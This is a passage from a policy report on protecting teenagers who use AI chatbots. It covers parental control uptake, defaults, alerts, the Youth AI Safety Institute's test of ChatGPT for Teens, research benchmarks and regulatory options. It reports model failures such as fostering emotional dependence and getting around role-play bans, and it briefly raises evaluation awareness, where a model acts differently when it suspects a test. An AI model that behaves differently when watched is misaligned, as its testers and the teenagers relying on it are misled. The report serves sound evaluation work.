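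All these numbers are now more than two years old, and newer ones are vague. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) announced that the number of American teenagers under supervision had "more than doubled" in a year, without giving either number. That could mean a rise from 2 to 5 percent or from 20 to 45 percent. Swift's *Meta executive, Tennessee expert offer different views of teen protection priorities* (2026) reported that a psychologist testifying for Tennessee in its lawsuit against Meta in August 2026 described uptake as very low. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in another trial that month that he couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls on.

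There appears to be no public figure for how many parents use the controls in ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI. Torney and Radesky listed the number of linked ChatGPT accounts among the things OpenAI still had to disclose. The closest available figure is for Snapchat, where Snap says parents can use Family Center to turn off the chatbot, My AI. In early 2024, fewer than 1 percent of Snapchat's teenage users had a linked parent who could do that.

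### Why surveys give higher numbers

Parents report using controls far more often than these records suggest. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) describes an online survey of 1,000 American parents of children aged 10 to 17, and of 1,000 children in that age range. Ipsos, a polling company, ran the survey with the institute and several of the institute's members, including TikTok.

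| Control | Date | Uptake | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip | 2001 | 7% of parents | Survey |
| V-chip | 2007 | 15% of parents | Survey |
| Any control on a child's tablet | 2025 | 51% of parents | Survey |
| Any control on a child's smartphone | 2025 | 47% of parents | Survey |
| Any control on a games console | 2025 | 35% of parents | Survey |
| Instagram supervision | End of 2022 | Under 10% of teenagers | Company insiders |
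| Snapchat Family Center | Early 2024 | About 0.7% of daily teenage users | Company record |
| Discord Family Center | Early 2024 | About 0.6% of monthly users under 18 | Company record |

The smartphone figure could be about 70 times Snapchat's without nearly all the parents exaggerating. A parent can limit Snapchat through the phone's own settings without appearing in Snap's records. Someone who set a single time limit two years ago can also truthfully claim to use parental controls. Some parents probably overstate what they do, since saying yes makes them look responsible, but we can't tell from the survey how many.

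A chatbot company that wants to know how many families its controls reach should therefore count linked accounts. Surveys are more useful for finding out why the other parents haven't linked theirs.

### An estimate for a chatbot

ChatGPT's parental controls, launched in September 2025, require a step that the V-chip did not. A parent sends an invitation, and the teenager has to accept it before the parent can manage any settings, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. Teenagers can also invite a parent. The Decoder reported that they can remove the link later, which notifies the parent.

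Suppose 1,000 families each have a teenager who uses such a chatbot. The estimate below uses the V-chip's 2001 rates for awareness and activation. It assumes that four in five teenagers accept the invitation and that 9 percent of linked parents, the top of the range reported for Instagram, change a setting.

| Step | Share who complete it | Families remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The control is available | 100% | 1,000 |
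| The parent knows about it | 47% | 470 |
| The parent tries to turn it on | 36% | 169 |
| The teenager accepts | 80% | 135 |
| The parent changes a setting | 9% | 12 |

The estimate of 135 linked families per 1,000 is probably too high. Instagram had fewer than 100 per 1,000 teenagers, and Snapchat had about 7. Kaiser's survey also included parents of children as young as 2, and those parents may be keener to block things than the parents of a 16-year-old. ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18, so about 700,000 teenagers would be linked at Snapchat's rate and 13.5 million at the estimated rate. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many teenagers have linked accounts.

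A parent who links an account but doesn't change the settings may agree with them and can still receive alerts, so this last step matters less than it may seem.

### House rules and other reasons not to use a control

Low uptake doesn't always mean that a control has failed. The Parents Television Council commissioned a poll in which only 11 percent of respondents had used the V-chip or their cable box's controls in the past week, and took this as proof that the technology had failed. An article on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to media regulation, pointed out that the poll covered all households and that about 68 percent of American homes had no children under 18. If all the users in the poll lived in homes with children, about a third of those homes were using a control.

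The article predicted that even a better poll would find few families using the V-chip, because many prefer house rules, such as keeping the television in the living room or banning it until homework is done. In a 2006 Kaiser survey of families with infants and preschoolers, 85 percent of the parents who let their children watch television had rules about what they could watch, and 63 percent of those parents said they always enforced them. Parents of older teenagers may trust them to choose for themselves. When a family doesn't use the V-chip because they never wanted to block anything, that doesn't mean it failed.

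House rules, such as keeping phones out of bedrooms or homework chats at the kitchen table, work less well for chatbots. A parent who walks past a television can see a shooting on the screen, but a chatbot conversation about self-harm looks much like one about algebra from across the room, so parents depend on their children to tell them. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 89 percent of children said they felt comfortable going to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. Yet in the Common Sense Media census, only a third of the children who said a chatbot had shown them something unsuitable had told a trusted adult.

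Some parents want controls but are put off by the work. For Parent Zone's *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), a researcher at the British family-advice organization set up accounts for an adult and a 13-year-old, then looked for every safety setting. Eight platforms that had 121 tools in 2023 had 747 in 2026. Part of the increase comes from a new counting method that treats each option in a bundle as a separate tool, and most of the growth was in settings for users rather than for parents. Across 13 services, including ChatGPT, the researcher found 966 tools.

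Finding and activating all the tools took three and a half hours, down from seven in 2023. That is about 13 seconds per tool, for a researcher who worked methodically and didn't have to discuss each one with a teenager. The researcher couldn't open X's parental tools, so counted the ones X lists without verifying them. The total also excludes the time needed to register for those tools. X asks for the parent's identity document and the child's birth certificate, and warns that processing can take 60 days.

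Even parents who get involved may not change much. Meta and the University of Chicago followed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. A witness in New Mexico's case against Meta testified that the unpublished study found parental involvement had little effect on teenagers' problematic use, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico's case against parent company of Facebook, Instagram enters third week*. This is weaker evidence against controls than it seems, because parents may step in when a child already has a problem, which would hide any benefit. By contrast, the Family Online Safety Institute's survey found more controls in homes where children had less screen time. That doesn't prove the controls worked, because strict parents who install them may also limit screen time in other ways.

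### Protective defaults

A default protects a child whose parents have never opened the settings. When Instagram first launched two of its tools, users had to turn them on themselves. SBS reported that, according to internal documents shown in court, uptake was 1.8 percent for Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and 8.7 percent for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night.

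When Take a Break launched in 2021, Meta told the public that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. That can be true even if few people use the reminders. If 1.8 percent of users turn on a reminder and 90 percent of them keep it, 1.6 percent of users still have it on. Mosseri admitted that Meta hadn't disclosed the low uptake, but said the company later turned the features on by default for teenagers.

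George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that his team had wanted to do that earlier for younger teenagers, but the company's leaders refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, meaning measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). An optional control barely affects those measures if few people use it, but a default that works lowers them across the whole age group, which gives the company a reason to resist it.

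Meta says 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions since Instagram began placing all teenagers in restricted accounts. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure doesn't measure how many like them. On Snapchat, teenagers could change their default settings without a parent's consent, and in 2024 Snap told senators it had no data on how many did.

Defaults also depend on the age check. If a service recognizes 88 percent of its minors, as OpenAI's reported 12 percent miss rate implies, and 97 percent of those keep the default, it protects about 85 percent of minors. This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' figures, but it is more than eight times the share of teenagers that Instagram's opt-in supervision had reached by the end of 2022.

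The disadvantage of a default is that it applies one company's judgment to millions of families. A filter that wrongly blocks information about contraception will block it for nearly everyone, including teenagers whose parents would have allowed it. Optional controls handle such exceptions well. Meta explains that teenagers on Instagram can't loosen the default content setting without a parent's permission, which parents can give only if they have turned on supervision. California's chatbot law takes a similar approach to memory and time limits. Parents who want an exception have a reason to link their accounts, and the others don't have to do anything. But a 17-year-old whose parents won't or can't link an account has to keep the default.

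The AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* describes a settlement with the states that uses both methods. Meta would stop showing like counts on posts to users under 18 and make its parental controls easier to use.

ChatGPT also combines default protections with ones that depend on parents. Its filter for sensitive content is on by default for teenagers, who can't turn it off, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Quiet hours and safety alerts require a linked parent. OpenAI can't alert a parent it has no way to contact, so safety alerts, which are meant for the most dangerous situations, reach only families who have linked their accounts.

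### Alerts and a teenager's privacy

Unlike the V-chip, which could block programs, a chatbot can also alert parents when a child is in trouble. OpenAI notifies linked parents about possible self-harm and, since August 2026, about eating disorders. In July 2026 it also began alerting them when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. OpenAI says these ban alerts aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion, general anger or abstract questions.

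Such an alert could save a life if a teenager has told only a chatbot about a suicide plan. But it also reveals something the teenager chose not to tell their parents. A teenager who expects that may stop confiding in the chatbot, or use it without logging in, which may mean fewer protections. Some parents will respond with anger instead of help, and a few are the reason the child is in distress. California's law accounts for this by forbidding alerts that risk serious harm to the child.

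Other services try to limit what parents see. Snapchat shows them a teenager's friends and recent contacts but not the contents of private conversations. Instagram shows parents general categories of a teenager's interests and tells the teenager that parents can see them, according to *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens' Instagram algorithms* (Mathur, 2026). In some countries, Meta also plans to notify parents when a teenager adds a new interest. Meta's examples, such as basketball and musicals, are harmless, but a category related to religion or sexuality could reveal something private about a teenager without showing parents any posts.

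A chatbot alert could follow the same principle by naming the danger and suggesting what a parent might do, without quoting the conversation. But a parent may need some details from the conversation, such as whether the child has pills in the bedroom. The case for sharing more is strongest when the danger is immediate, and much weaker when a 16-year-old has been asking about sex or politics.

Many alerts will also be wrong, even with a good classifier. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users, 10 percent of whom have a linked parent, and 1 percent of teenagers in both groups are in a serious crisis in a given month. The classifier detects 80 percent of the crises and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among the 100,000 linked teenagers, it would send 800 correct alerts and 990 false ones. More than half the parents who received an alert would have a child who wasn't in crisis,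 and some would ignore the next one.

A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more crises. Missed alerts are already a concern, since the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received no alerts from their new accounts. Torney and Radesky warn that unreliable alerts may give parents a false sense of safety, because a parent who has signed up may assume that no alert means the child is fine.

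In the same example, 10,000 teenagers are in crisis, and alerts reach the parents of 800. A better classifier could raise that to 1,000 at most, because the other 9,000 teenagers have no linked parent. Protection for those 9,000 has to come from the chatbot's replies.

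## Testing whether the model follows its rules for young users

A teenager with no parent linked to their account depends on the chatbot's replies, and a company's written rules don't show what those replies will be. To find out, someone has to pose as a teenager, ask hard questions many times and compare the replies with the rules.

The fullest public test of this kind is the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, published on October 7, 2026. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it fixes the problems. The detailed results are more mixed than the overall rating.

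### A test before and after the launch

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's teen mode on August 18. The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts from July 13 to August 17, and from August 25 to September 28 it ran the same prompts again with the new mode switched on. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half of them before the launch. Most accounts gave the user's age as 13 to 17, and nearly all kept the default settings.

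The most important part was a set of 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific medical or mental health professional, or a general medical service. A reply that offered none of these counted as a missed referral, even if it urged the teenager to talk to a parent.

The Youth AI Safety Institute applies its strictest standard to five severe harms, which it calls Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and the reinforcement of delusions. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a product must currently recognize at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures.

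Using the same prompts in both rounds makes the comparison fairer, but it can't isolate the effect of teen mode because, as the institute acknowledges, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, in the middle of the second round.

### Crisis replies

ChatGPT mostly avoided giving harmful help. It refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in the institute's main set, before and after the launch, and generally did not give self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. In one exchange on a 13-year-old's account, it declined to name a minimum number of calories and wouldn't help the user hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. It recognized symptoms of physical danger and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a pediatrician.

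It was less reliable at directing teenagers to outside help. The table gives the results for the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
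| Urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26 percent of the warranted referrals, up from 23 percent before. That three-point rise is about six replies out of 201, which could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance.

At least three-quarters of the replies that gave no crisis resource must still have told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, because only 6 percent of all replies failed to suggest one. That advice is useful if the teenager has a sympathetic parent, but it is poor advice for a teenager whose parent is violent.

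The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent on depression, from 64 to 32 percent on psychosis, and from 88 to 77 percent on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 percent on substance use. Yet ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which the experts thought warranted one. A teenager who gets a hotline number after asking about concentrating in class may stop reading such notices.

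Results for three of the five severe harms fell below the 95 percent threshold: suicide and self-harm, delusions, and disordered eating. On suicide and self-harm, 88 percent of replies offered some resource, the same as before the launch. For eating disorders, the share rose from 78 to 83 percent.

After the launch, the replies were about half as long, but their reading level on the matched mental health prompts rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth, which is too hard for many 13-year-olds. The share of replies to crisis prompts that contained a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint at that moment, fell from almost all to 13 percent. Clinicians ask such questions because the answers can reveal an emergency.

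Some failures came from the software around the model. ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between two replies during a conversation about hearing voices, and it asked for an App Store rating an hour into another about disordered eating. Training the model better wouldn't fix either problem, and testing the model alone would never reveal them.

### Friendship, role-play and homework

OpenAI's rules for teenagers forbid the model to imply that it has feelings or to encourage emotional dependence. The institute tested whether the model followed these rules with 168 prompts on a 13-year-old's and a 17-year-old's account. Most replies were functionally the same before and after the launch, and a few were nearly identical. The model named a favorite color. In both rounds, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" when a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too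 much.

The model handled the teenager's risky relationships with people much better than the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult about a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely about the attachment.

The model seemed to enforce its ban on romance only when the wording was obviously romantic. It refused when testers said they had a crush or wanted a kiss, but when they asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as their partner. When asked to act out a violent scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, the model refused in one sentence and began the scene in the next. A grader that checked only for a refusal would have marked that reply as a success.

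The protection for schoolwork was the easiest to get around. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 homework tests, although it first showed a reminder about Study Mode in 91 percent of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80 percent of assignments. Parents can schedule Study Hours, during which the app adds a short tag to each message, but a teenager who deletes the tag gets the ordinary chatbot back.

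*ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios this exit is intentional. The company had consulted education experts and teenagers and wanted a flexible tool instead of a lock, though a parent who sets Study Hours may well expect a lock. The institute and OpenAI agree about how the feature behaves but disagree about its purpose.

Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats, so the software probably measures the length of each chat rather than a teenager's total time in the app.

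### Why the parental alerts failed

To test the alerts, the institute created four fictional teenagers aged 13 to 17, each in a crisis involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. Testers posed as them on the new parent-linked accounts for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour, and no alert arrived.

The institute's longer tests did produce four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one 13-year-old's account, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. That account's two alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which warranted a resource. This account also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the subject. Neither showed when the conversation had taken place, and ChatGPT sent no more as the testers continued.

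The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. The results fit that conclusion, but the accounts also differed in other ways. The accounts that produced no alerts were new, free and recently linked, while those that did were paid accounts that testers had used for weeks.

OpenAI said an account must be linked for about three hours before parent alerts can work. A spokesperson told Tech Times UK that the company uses this time to check the parent's identity, so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

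The institute replied that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for more than three hours, but it did not say how many. If most had been, OpenAI's explanation fails, but if only one or two had, much of the test shows little about how alerts normally work. The institute could settle this by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

### Accounts registered as 13, 17 and 19

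The institute also compared accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds and found no detectable difference in language, complexity or subject matter in any part of the test. The model wasn't necessarily breaking OpenAI's rules, which put everyone from 13 to 17 in one band. But the most detailed test of a teen mode provides no evidence that a chatbot can adjust its behavior between early and late adolescence.

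Testers tried to get ChatGPT's age prediction to move accounts registered to 19-year-olds into teen mode. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. The accounts stayed in the adult version, even though the model responded to the stated age. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes a reply that began, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

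OpenAI told Axios that a prediction can take up to two weeks, because the system relies on several signals and doesn't simply accept a stated age. In the meantime, users get extra content protections, though weaker ones than in teen mode. The institute stopped after one week, so the system might still have moved the accounts later.

OpenAI's caution is reasonable after a single remark, since a parent or novelist might write in a child's voice. It is harder to defend when the user repeatedly says they are 13. An adult mistakenly placed in teen mode can verify their age, but a child can spend two weeks in the adult version. Parents could also mistake age-aware replies for proof that teen mode is on.

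### OpenAI's reply and the institute's funding

OpenAI said it didn't believe the testing "accurately reflects how ChatGPT's teen safeguards work in practice". It told Axios that its own larger-scale data showed more crisis hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the same period.

Both could be right, because the institute sent a fixed set of prompts while OpenAI counted what happened among millions of users. But OpenAI's count of hotline displays would also rise if more teenagers brought up suicide after the summer holidays. The useful figure is the share of crisis conversations in which a teenager saw a hotline, before and after the launch. OpenAI could calculate this but doesn't appear to have published it.

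The institute takes money from the industry it tests. Its parent organization, Common Sense Media, receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute's starting budget was $20 million a year, and its backers include the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. It is hard to argue that this money bought OpenAI a lenient rating, but someone could suspect a bias toward Anthropic, a competitor that doesn't admit minors. The institute says funders have no influence over its results, and it let OpenAI correct facts in the draft but not change the ratings.

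A more practical weakness is that the institute didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another. It's simple to judge whether a reply names a hotline, but two reviewers could easily disagree about whether it "talks like a friend." Publishing all the prompts and replies would let other people score them again.

### OpenAI's own tests

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card that reports tests of the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of how the model responds to users under 18 in six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Many of the prompts come from difficult conversations that users had with ChatGPT, and some are attempts to get around the rules.

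GPT-6 Astra followed the teen rules better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories. It improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to training the new protections for minors into the model itself instead of relying only on filters around it.

The two organizations mainly measured different things, so these results don't contradict the institute's. A model can get better at withholding dangerous information while naming hotlines less often. The institute also found that ChatGPT rarely provided dangerous information.

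OpenAI warns that its scores don't estimate how often a teenager will see a bad reply, because it chose unusually hard cases. A failure rate of 10 percent on such prompts might mean a rate far below 1 percent in ordinary use. OpenAI also says that scores from different system cards generally aren't comparable, since its policies, graders and prompts change. So a reader can see that a new model did better than the previous one but can't follow progress over several years. OpenAI would have to keep some of the prompts and the grading method fixed to make that possible.

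### What research benchmarks add

Academic researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the replies. They usually test a model directly, without the age check, filters and alerts of a finished product. That makes it easy to compare many models and vary one thing at a time.

KID-Bench, from 2026, varied the information models received about the user's age. Scores rose by 8.6 to 46.8 percent when the conversation contained hints that the user was a child, and rose further when the age was stated. This is the clearest evidence so far that models can tailor their replies to a child when they have that information. It also helps explain the institute's experience with the 19-year-olds' accounts, since a model can respond to a child's age in the text even if the service hasn't changed any settings.

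A percentage increase doesn't show how good the result was. A model that improves by 46.8 percent from a score of 50 reaches about 73, while one that improves by 8.6 percent from 80 reaches about 87, so the model that adapts more may still be the worse choice for a child.

KID-Bench also found that quality fell over long conversations. Tests that send one prompt and score one reply therefore tend to make chatbots look safer than they are for teenagers who talk to them for hours.

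*SproutBench* (2025), by Xing and colleagues, divided childhood into three stages: up to 6, 7 to 12, and 13 to 18. The researchers wrote 1,283 prompts to bring out problems such as emotional dependence, loss of privacy and the imitation of dangerous behavior, and tested them on 47 models. Models that scored higher for interactivity tended to score lower for age-appropriateness. If that pattern holds in finished products, a company that makes its chatbot more interactive to please teenagers may make it less suitable for them.

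In *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), Jiao and colleagues used a smaller set of 200 prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. People labeled the replies and rated the refusals on a scale from 0 to 5. The tests showed serious failures among well-known models. But many of the prompts came from collections written to test models in general, so they may not reflect how indirectly a 9-year-old would ask. A scale built around refusals also suits some subjects better than others, because a flat refusal is a good answer to a request for a weapon but a bad one to a child who mentions self-harm.

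Other researchers used software to play the child. For *LLM Safety for Children* (2025), Rath and colleagues built simulated children with different personalities and interests and had them talk to six models. The models did worst on material that is harmful to children but not to adults, which suggests that general safety training doesn't fully carry over to children. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025), Murali and colleagues simulated children at four stages of development. They scored whole conversations on nine qualities, including privacy and emotional support, and weighted each quality by the child's age. The models' weaknesses varied with the simulated child's age.

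That last result is the best argument for testing each age band separately, because a model that passes as a companion for a 16-year-old may fail with an 8-year-old. It doesn't show that separate rules for each band would work better than one careful rule for all minors. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same model under both approaches. The three 2025 studies with named age groups tested models that companies have since replaced, so their methods are now more useful than their scores.

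### Rewriting and filtering replies

CR4T is one of two projects from 2026 that tried to correct a model's replies after they were written. It rewrites replies to make them suitable for teenagers. This has an advantage over blocking, since a teenager who asks about contraception still gets an answer. But the rewriting model can make its own mistakes, such as cutting a blunt warning that the teenager needed.

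SaplingGuard filters replies using a profile of the young user. It reduced the share of harmful replies to benchmark prompts from 17.1 to 5.3 percent, a drop of about 69 percent. But if failures were independent, a child who sent 20 similar prompts would still have a 66 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply, compared with 98 percent without the filter. Ordinary conversations should produce fewer harmful replies, because benchmark prompts are usually written to provoke them.

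Unlike a single teen mode, a filter that uses a profile could, for example, block calorie advice for a 17-year-old with a history of anorexia but not for the rest of the swimming team. But the profile would have to include the anorexia. New York's law would restrict a chatbot's use of such information from an earlier session, and many families wouldn't want a company to keep it. An incorrect profile could also remove a protection from a child who needs it.

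### Who plays the child and who grades the reply

In all of these tests, adults or software play the children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's researchers try to write as teenagers do, using real conversations as examples, but the institute concedes in *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* that a researcher running a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product". A tester in a fictional crisis tends to state the problem within a few messages, whereas a real teenager may complain about a friend for three weeks first. Simulated children have a further problem, because the model that plays them learned how children talk mostly from text that adults wrote.

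The chatbot may also behave differently if the conversation looks like a test. OpenAI lists this possibility, called evaluation awareness, among the limits of its general alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. No one seems to have measured how much it affects tests with teenage personas.

Researchers often use a second model to grade the replies, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. The institute asks how anyone can know that what such a grader labels "harmful" matches what harms a child. If the grader and the chatbot learned from similar material, both may fail to recognize the same harms. Researchers can check for this by having clinicians grade a random sample that includes replies the grader passed, since checking only the flagged replies would reveal its false alarms but not the harmful replies it missed.

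The main limitation of these tests is that they measure whether a reply follows a rule or satisfies an expert, but not whether it helps children. An expert might prefer a message with a hotline number, while a frightened 14-year-old might close the app on seeing it.

OpenAI could learn more from its gradual release of the teen features. For several weeks, some teenagers had them and similar teenagers did not. If the order was random, the company could compare how often each group contacted a crisis line from the app, used the app after midnight or returned to it after a serious disclosure. These figures would be only partial signs of how a teenager is doing. A proper study would ask teenagers and their parents about this over many months, with their consent.

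### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a tester holds 300 independent conversations with a chatbot and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percent

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. In general, when a test finds no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of conversations tested.

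| Conversations with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A company could show that its model meets a 95 percent threshold with only 60 test conversations, if the model made no errors in them. The same threshold would allow the model to miss 50,000 out of a million crises.

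Frequent failures take far fewer conversations to find. If parental alerts worked half the time on new accounts, the chance of 13 accounts in a row producing none would be about 1 in 8,000, so the institute's sample was large enough to expose a serious problem. Whether the accounts were ready to send alerts is still disputed, and a larger sample with the same flaw wouldn't have settled that.

The conversations also have to be independent and typical of what teenagers write. Because replies vary, the institute often repeats its prompts, which is a sensible way to measure how a model handles one question. But 300 repeats of a question about dieting don't test how the model handles gambling, and even 30,000 varied conversations in English would be weak evidence of how it answers a teenager in Spanish.

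### How often to test again

A clean result applies only to the version tested. Between September 3 and November 17, 2026, OpenAI published safety information about new or updated models five times, or once every 19 days on average. The institute's second round of testing alone took five weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two of its models, came out on October 7, the same day as the institute's assessment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on October 26 and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

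At that pace, the results of an annual test would be out of date for most of the year, and so would those of the audits that California requires every two years. A company could instead run a shorter test before each release and leave the full assessment for larger changes. The shorter test could use 300 new conversations for each of the institute's five severe harms, or 1,500 per version. If each conversation took ten minutes to hold and score, the test would take 250 hours, or about a week for six people.

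Testing only at releases would miss unannounced changes, such as a new hidden instruction or a different filter threshold. How often to test for them depends on how much harm could build up between tests. Suppose teenagers have a million conversations a week with a chatbot on sensitive subjects, and an unannounced change makes it fail in 1 percent of them, or 10,000 a week. A test of 300 conversations has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure. If the company runs the test every week, it will usually catch the problem within a week. If it runs the test once a year, the change could cause up to 520,000 failures before anyone looks. At the same failure rate, a homework app with 10,000 such conversations a week would produce only 100 failures a week, so its maker might reasonably test once a month.

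A small decline is much harder to catch than a new fault. A company would need about 2,300 conversations with each version to have a good chance of noticing that a failure rate had risen from 1 to 2 percent. For a chatbot with a million sensitive conversations a week, that rise would mean 10,000 more weekly failures. Testing on this scale would probably require automated graders, with clinicians checking a sample of their decisions each time.

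## Choosing between tailoring by age, excluding minors and one standard for everyone

Tests can show how often a teen mode fails, but a company or legislature also has to decide whether to have one, exclude minors, or give users of every age the same protection.

### Five policies and who supports them

OpenAI offers one product that adapts to the user's age. If the age estimate is right, adults keep most of their freedom and teenagers keep a tool they use for school. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, praised the company for admitting that safety, freedom and privacy can conflict, but pointed out that ChatGPT relies on age prediction as its first line of defense rather than as a backstop.

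Another option is a separate product for children. Tech Policy Press noted that this would make clear which environment a child is in. A separate app could also have an accurate age rating, which is difficult for an app with two modes. The *Model State Law* proposed by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, would forbid companies from giving minors a chatbot that simulates feelings or a personal relationship. Companies could still offer a version without those features to minors and to anyone who hadn't verified their age.

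The sponsors of the GUARD Act want to exclude minors from AI companions. Character.AI voluntarily took a similar step, under pressure from several lawsuits, when it announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025). The change took effect on November 25 and affected about 10 percent of its 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company said regulators had asked how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", a concern that better filters wouldn't address. Character.AI still offers teenagers a restricted product, so its policy combines exclusion with a separate version.

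Three advocacy groups, EPIC, Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America, want to protect users of every age, mainly because, they argue, chatbots have seriously harmed adults too. Their model law, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), treats chatbots as products and would make companies liable for injuries even if they took all reasonable care. Companies would have to assess risks every month, remind users every hour that they are talking to software, and stop using conversations to target ads. A few rules would apply only to minors, including a ban on training models on their conversations.

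The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposes both bans and universal age checks. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) proposes a "child flag" that parents could turn on when they set up a child's device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content on flagged devices. Everyone else could use them without proving their age. ITIF prefers this to the GUARD Act, which a Senate committee approved unanimously in April 2026.

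### Who bears the mistakes

| Policy | A minor mistaken for an adult | An adult mistaken for a minor | What a teenager loses | Data needed to establish age | Reason for teenagers to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adaptive product | Gets the adult version | Gets the teen version until they prove their age | Some subjects and features | Activity of all users, plus documents or selfies for appeals | Moderate |
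| Separate product | Gets the adult product | Has to use the children's product or prove their age | More, if the children's product is narrow | Proof of age for the adult product | Moderate to strong |
| Exclusion | Gets the adult product | Loses access until they prove their age | The whole service or its main feature | Proof of age from most or all users | Strong |
| Same protections for all | Keeps every protection | Loses nothing extra | Nothing because of age | None for the shared rules | Weak, unless the rules are strict |
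| Parent-set flag | Gets the adult version if no parent sets the flag | Rarely happens | Age-restricted content | Very little | Moderate |

A minor who slips past an exclusion may be worse off than one who slips past an adaptive product's age check. A company that officially has no young users has little reason to train its model to answer them well. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. One user described a chatbot that continued with sexual language during role-play after they told it they were underage. A law that excludes minors should still require the chatbot to respond properly when a user says they are 14.

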